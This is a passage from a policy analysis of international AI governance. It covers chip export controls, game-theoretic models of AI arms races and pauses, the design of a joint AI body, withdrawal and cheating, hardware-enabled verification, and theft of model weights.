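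Members of Nordhaus's club do not charge each other penalty tariffs, which is much of the reason to join. Pax Silica's members have no such guarantee. They may still gain investment or influence, but an outsider could reasonably doubt that joining would secure its supply of chips.

The United States could also put more pressure on its partners to enforce its controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes proposals in the Senate to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Trager and colleagues' plan would also make members enforce export controls, but under standards the members had agreed on. If one government sets the rules and changes them at short notice, its partners may look for suppliers it does not control.

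### An incentive to join or a reason to build?

Supporters of chip denial can argue that outsiders will join once exclusion becomes expensive enough. The November rule gives this view some support. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit of investment related to data centres since 2021, and two companies in that business lost nearly a fifth of their market value the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Singapore opened talks with Washington about how the rule would work. Before the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

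Neither country will be able to make its own advanced AI chips soon, so both have strong reasons to accept some supervision in return for American chips. A body with fairer rules could probably win their cooperation too, but neither country is competing to build the most capable AI.

China has a better alternative. Investors seem to have expected the November rule to hurt its AI developers while helping its chipmakers. The day after the announcement, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while shares in the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation rose by as much as 9%.

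By late 2025 Beijing had itself barred China's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% a few years earlier to almost nothing. Washington later allowed some Chinese customers to buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, but Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that it had stopped those shipments, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Once Chinese companies have replaced American chips, a future body will have less to offer them or threaten them with.

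The United States has responded to Chinese pressure in much the same way. Its dependence on Chinese minerals helped inspire Pax Silica, and in November Trump claimed that the country would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months. That timetable looks very optimistic given China's share of refining. But each government treated the other's controls as a reason to become self-sufficient, even while negotiating for supplies.

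These cases don't fully test denial as an incentive, because the United States never offered China full access to chips in return for joining an AI body or accepting safety rules. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China could therefore get them without agreeing to anything. A body would give states a better reason to cooperate if it promised to restore supplies as soon as they met clear conditions.

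China would still have to believe the promise would last. It has seen the rules change several times in two years, so it would be sensible to keep building its own chip industry after joining, in case members cut it off again. The body could reduce that fear by guaranteeing several years of supply or letting members keep large stocks of chips, but either would weaken its power to punish a member that broke the rules.

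## Does a joint body slow the arms race or speed it up?

A state that joins a joint body but keeps building its own chips can still race. Whether it does depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do. Several researchers have studied that choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models are very simple, but they help show which features of a joint body would matter most.

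### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

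A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team lowers its safety level until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger.

The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

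| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In this example, lower enmity always reduces the danger. A third team raises it, except when capability matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

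Teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's strength, including their own. A team that knows it is weak may take risks with safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to hurry. This counts against the argument that inspectors would calm a race by showing each government how strong the other is.

### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the highest score always wins. A number called decisiveness measures how reliably a lead produces victory. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 ahead of its rival's wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95% of the time.

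They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small shortcut is more likely to change the result. Openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above 6 in the case they plot. Below that, openness is safer, because states that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, and states with similar capabilities have less to gain from a shortcut.

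Inspection would therefore probably calm a race while nobody is sure how to build AGI. It could make the race worse later, if two governments learned that they were almost level and both thought they knew the remaining steps. That is a reason to agree early on limits as well as inspections.

The history of the atomic bomb fits this account fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. Spending on the Manhattan Project grew to 0.4% of American national income by 1944. The United States conducted the first test even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their own calculations had shown to be improbable.

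Misjudging a rival can also do harm. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed President Eisenhower that the Soviets really were ahead in a close contest, and he gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift.

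Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, and the cases are weak tests of it. The world was at war in 1942, which would explain the haste and secrecy without any theory of decisiveness. The missile contest was also partly about how many weapons each side had, while the model is about inventing a new one. Even the much larger literature on whether arms races lead to war has mixed results. There is still less evidence for AI, because no race to AGI has finished yet.

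### When both sides would rather stop

In both of those models, every state races and chooses only how carefully. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk that it loses control of its AI, a figure the paper draws from surveys of researchers. A pausing state takes no such risk, but it is less likely to beat a rival that races.

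A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version a safe loss is worth 0. Losing control reduces both states' payoffs by an amount that can be far greater than 1. The table gives each state's expected payoff when the two are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Under these conditions, a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | One races alone | The other pauses meanwhile | Both race | Stable outcome |
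|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

In the middle row, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.50. If one races instead, 85% of its wins are safe, worth 1 each, and 15% end in a loss of control, worth −2 each, so a win is worth 0.55 on average. It wins 82% of the time and gets nothing otherwise, so racing is worth 0.45, which is less than it would get by pausing.

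But if a state expects its rival to race, pausing is worth −0.06 and racing 0.13, so it races too. Both states prefer a joint pause, and only distrust prevents it. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a race makes great-power war and loss of control so likely that restraint serves each state's own interests.

At a cost of 1, each state gains by racing whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if they had paused. At a cost of 10, each would pause even if its rival raced. With these settings, a joint pause becomes stable once the cost passes 1.59, and a state would pause alone once it passes 8.86.

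Nobody can measure that cost, so a government can move from one row to another by changing its opinion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns against giving the numbers in such tables much weight beyond how they rank the outcomes. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that one of the pausing states still wins safely in the end. These assumptions fit very careful development better than a permanent halt.

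Roussel and colleagues believe that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and President Biden's order that companies share safety test results with the American government. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government reversed that order in January 2025. A leader can also worry about AI and still think losing to China would be worse.

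### What a joint body would change

Merging the leading rivals' projects has the clearest benefit. Armstrong and colleagues recommend it, together with building trust and sharing discoveries. In their model, if two bitter rivals who know nothing about their capabilities merge, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero, because a lone team has no reason to hurry. But the joint project has to replace the national ones. If the United States and China founded Goldstein and Salib's laboratory and kept their own frontier programmes, there would be three competitors, and the modelled chance of disaster would rise to 67%. Every other developer would also have to be far behind or under the same limits.

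An alliance against a rival reduces the number of competitors but may increase enmity. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If two of three teams join forces and enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of disaster stays at 44%. A larger rise in enmity would make the alliance more dangerous than the original contest.

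If everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. An alliance therefore makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. For example, if an alliance doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the lead reaches only 0.3 and enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3.

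The rival may still become less careful. The next table uses the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, again for the case where the winner takes everything. The leader's advantage is its chance of winning when both states race or both pause.

| Leader's chance of winning | Cost of losing control above which the rival would join a pause | What happens if the cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | Both pause or both race |
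| 73% | 2.79 | Both race |
| 88% | 3.56 | The leader pauses and the rival races |

A state that is far behind will probably lose if both sides proceed carefully, so it has more to gain from speed. When the gap is small, the lagging state's haste makes the leader race too. A leader with a large lead can stop racing, even though its rival still hopes to overtake it.

Sharing the gains could change this. If the loser received half as much as the winner, the figure in the last row would fall from 3.56 to about 1.3, and at a cost of 2 both states would pause. An alliance with a large lead would therefore have good reason to promise outsiders a substantial share, much larger than the 1% or so of equity that MacAskill's plan sets aside for China, though it would also have to make them believe the promise.

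Other models suggest that whether a wide gap raises or lowers the danger depends on how hostile the states are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap lowers the danger when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. By this reasoning, an alliance that Canada and Japan formed to compete with a friendly United States would be much less worrying than one aimed at China.

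A multinational project outside the two superpowers would add a competitor if it reached the frontier. The European Future AI Initiative is too small for this to matter yet. A stronger partnership could raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% in the simplest case, where enmity is at its maximum. To avoid increasing the danger in that case, it would also have to lower enmity by at least a third, which might happen if other countries had less to fear from an American or Chinese victory.

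A state that loses the race can still add to the danger by running risky tests, and Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to include this. When neither state knows its capability, both become less careful as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state still bears the full burden of its own caution but controls less of the total risk. It would then be worth helping outsiders with weak programmes to improve their safety, even if they had no chance of catching up.

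A body that did only safety research would make each competitor safer without changing the number of competitors, but it might also weaken the case for a pause. Suppose joint research cut the risk that a race ends in disaster from 15% to 5% without slowing anyone down. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with equal states, the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable would rise from 1.59 to about 6.8. Governments would race more readily, though each race would be less dangerous. That is probably an improvement if they were going to race anyway, and a loss if they were close to agreeing on a pause.

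### Would a lead buy safety or invite attack?

MacAskill wants a consortium with a lead large enough to let it slow down. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for an American lead. According to Rendall and colleagues, he proposed that the United States stay well ahead, use part of that lead for extra safety work when AI began to improve very quickly, and negotiate an international safety regime from its strong position.

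The leading country would have to be willing to let its lead shrink. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government is willing. It has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States as well as stop one abroad.

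Rules agreed in advance would make the promise more credible. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests several for an American government project. Its leaders would define which risks would require work to stop, and staff would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Technical experts on a board created by Congress could refuse permission to train a new model. A joint body could copy these rules, but its members would also need to agree which of them could order a stop and who could overrule it.

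A rival might attack while the leader was still taking precautions. States have started wars because they feared an enemy was about to become much stronger. A rival might be especially tempted if the leader's AI was visibly speeding up its own development.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would attack another country over its AI research. Cyberattacks might not work, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it expected to lose its independence.

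A shared lead could be less frightening if several governments had to approve its use, but more frightening if those governments were all military allies. Either way, the body would need a plan for what to do after winning. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the American project to find a way to use its advantage peacefully, without provoking other states or taking away their sovereignty, but accepts that this may be impossible. If it is, the project should be willing to put diplomacy ahead of that goal.

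The leader could also offer its rival a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead has little reason to share, and a rival close behind would rather try to win. So if a joint body widened its lead too much, it could lose interest in a deal that would have ended the race.

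### Learning inside, then leaving

A member of a joint laboratory can learn its methods, copy what it can, then withdraw and race against the others. The remaining members can cut off its access to the shared data centre, but its scientists will still know what they learned there. This danger is greatest in a laboratory that develops frontier models and much smaller in one that only tests them.

The pause model gives a rough idea of what would deter cheating. Suppose losing control of AI lowers a state's payoff by 1, the two states are equal, and one of them secretly starts to race. If the other never notices, the cheat's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.57. If the other notices in time and races too, the cheat's payoff falls to about 0.28. A 25% chance of a timely response is just enough to deter cheating. Deterring a government that saw no danger in AI would take a chance of about 72%.

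Even imperfect checks could therefore hold a body together if members could restart their own work quickly. Dismantling their entire national programmes when they join is risky, because a member with no chips or researchers could detect a departure but couldn't respond to it. But if every member keeps a large reserve programme, all of them are partly prepared to leave.

A notice period gives the other members time to respond if the departing state obeys it, but that state could prepare in secret and give notice only when it was ready. To guard against this, the MIRI draft would require the state to give up its large chip clusters first. Members of a joint laboratory would also have to decide whether a departing state could keep the latest model. Letting it keep the model would make leaving an easy way to start a race, but refusing might tempt the others to push a member out once they had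 used its money.

The freedom to leave can also help keep the peace. Stafford and Trager's bargain holds because the lagging state can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. Without that threat, the leader could benefit from the other state's restraint and share nothing in return. The best arrangement probably lets members leave, but not suddenly, and gives those who stay enough time and equipment to avoid defeat.

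### Detecting a sprint or preventing it

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that could help enforce such an arrangement. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which could produce trustworthy statements about what the chip had done and what it would do. The enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it.

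States could use this equipment to detect forbidden work or to prevent it. If an agreement relied on detection, the processor would report, for example, that a group of chips had carried out a training run above the limit, and the other members would decide how to respond. For prevention, the rules would be built into the chips, which would block the run.

Preventing violations depends less on politics than detecting them does. A member that detects a violation still has to persuade the others to respond, and under a treaty like the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto the response. If chips block prohibited work themselves, no country can veto enforcement that way. But governments have more to fear from such chips, because a hidden flaw might let one group of countries restrict another's chips. A mistaken rule could also block useful research everywhere until members agreed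 to change it.

When a joint body's rules are built into a country's AI chips, their effect on an arms race depends on whether they still apply after the country leaves. If they expire, the country can still race ahead, and the other members get only a warning. A country whose chips remain restricted can't use them freely even after it leaves. Keeping the rules in force can therefore make the body more stable by making membership less voluntary. The body could instead keep the restrictions during a notice period and then lift them, though a country that had already decided to cheat could use that time to look for a way around them.

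Countries would first have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. To ease such fears, rival groups of countries could design the new system together and justify each choice. They could also put two processors in each device, one from each side, and have the device shut down if their outputs didn't match. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors.

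Factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing perhaps one finished device in every thousand. If a country had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time. If it had altered only 100, the chance would be less than 10%. Sampling is therefore good at catching the large-scale cheating that a frontier training run needs, but poor at catching small-scale cheating. A few altered chips might be enough to retrain an existing model for a forbidden purpose, and a single chip might be enough to steal the model.

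None of this yet exists in a form that rival governments could rely on. Commercial security chips already perform some of the functions, but Aarne and Petrie think many would not be secure enough for an international agreement. The world also has many AI chips without such a device, so members would need to register these chips and stop anyone from stockpiling them. Small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably still escape oversight.

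Governments can already use simpler checks, such as the inspections and electricity measurements in the MIRI draft. These would make the biggest facilities hard to hide, but they would not prove what their chips had computed.

### Theft and leaks

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. A joint body could provide that help and keep the weights at one well-guarded site instead of at several poorly protected companies. But members will want their own staff in the laboratory, and perhaps their own copies of the model, which would undo some of the benefit.

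Suppose each site that holds a copy of the model weights has a 2% chance of having it stolen in any year. With one site, the chance of at least one theft over five years is about 10%. With ten independent sites, it is about 64%. Splitting the weights among the founders, as in MacAskill's plan, would protect only the stored copies. A researcher could still memorize an important idea and take it elsewhere.

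Theft would weaken the argument for a lead. If a rival can steal each new model within weeks, the body cannot slow down for a year of safety work without being overtaken, and it will have funded the rival's progress. The rival might also get the model without learning how to run it safely. A member whose work was stolen might start hiding its work from the other members, which would remove much of their reason for belonging.

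A rival that has the same AI model, however, has less reason to fear a sudden defeat. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory depends on this effect. It can also help in the pause model, because a rival that has caught up gives up less by joining a pause than one that is far behind. But the effect depends on how much both governments fear losing control. If they fear it only a little, two equal states race, and the theft has removed the leader's chance to be careful. An agreed transfer would be safer than theft, because both governments would know what the rival had received.

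A body can share safety methods without giving away its most powerful models. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing ways to keep AI under human control, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Tests for dangerous behaviour and procedures for shutting a model down seem like good things to share first.
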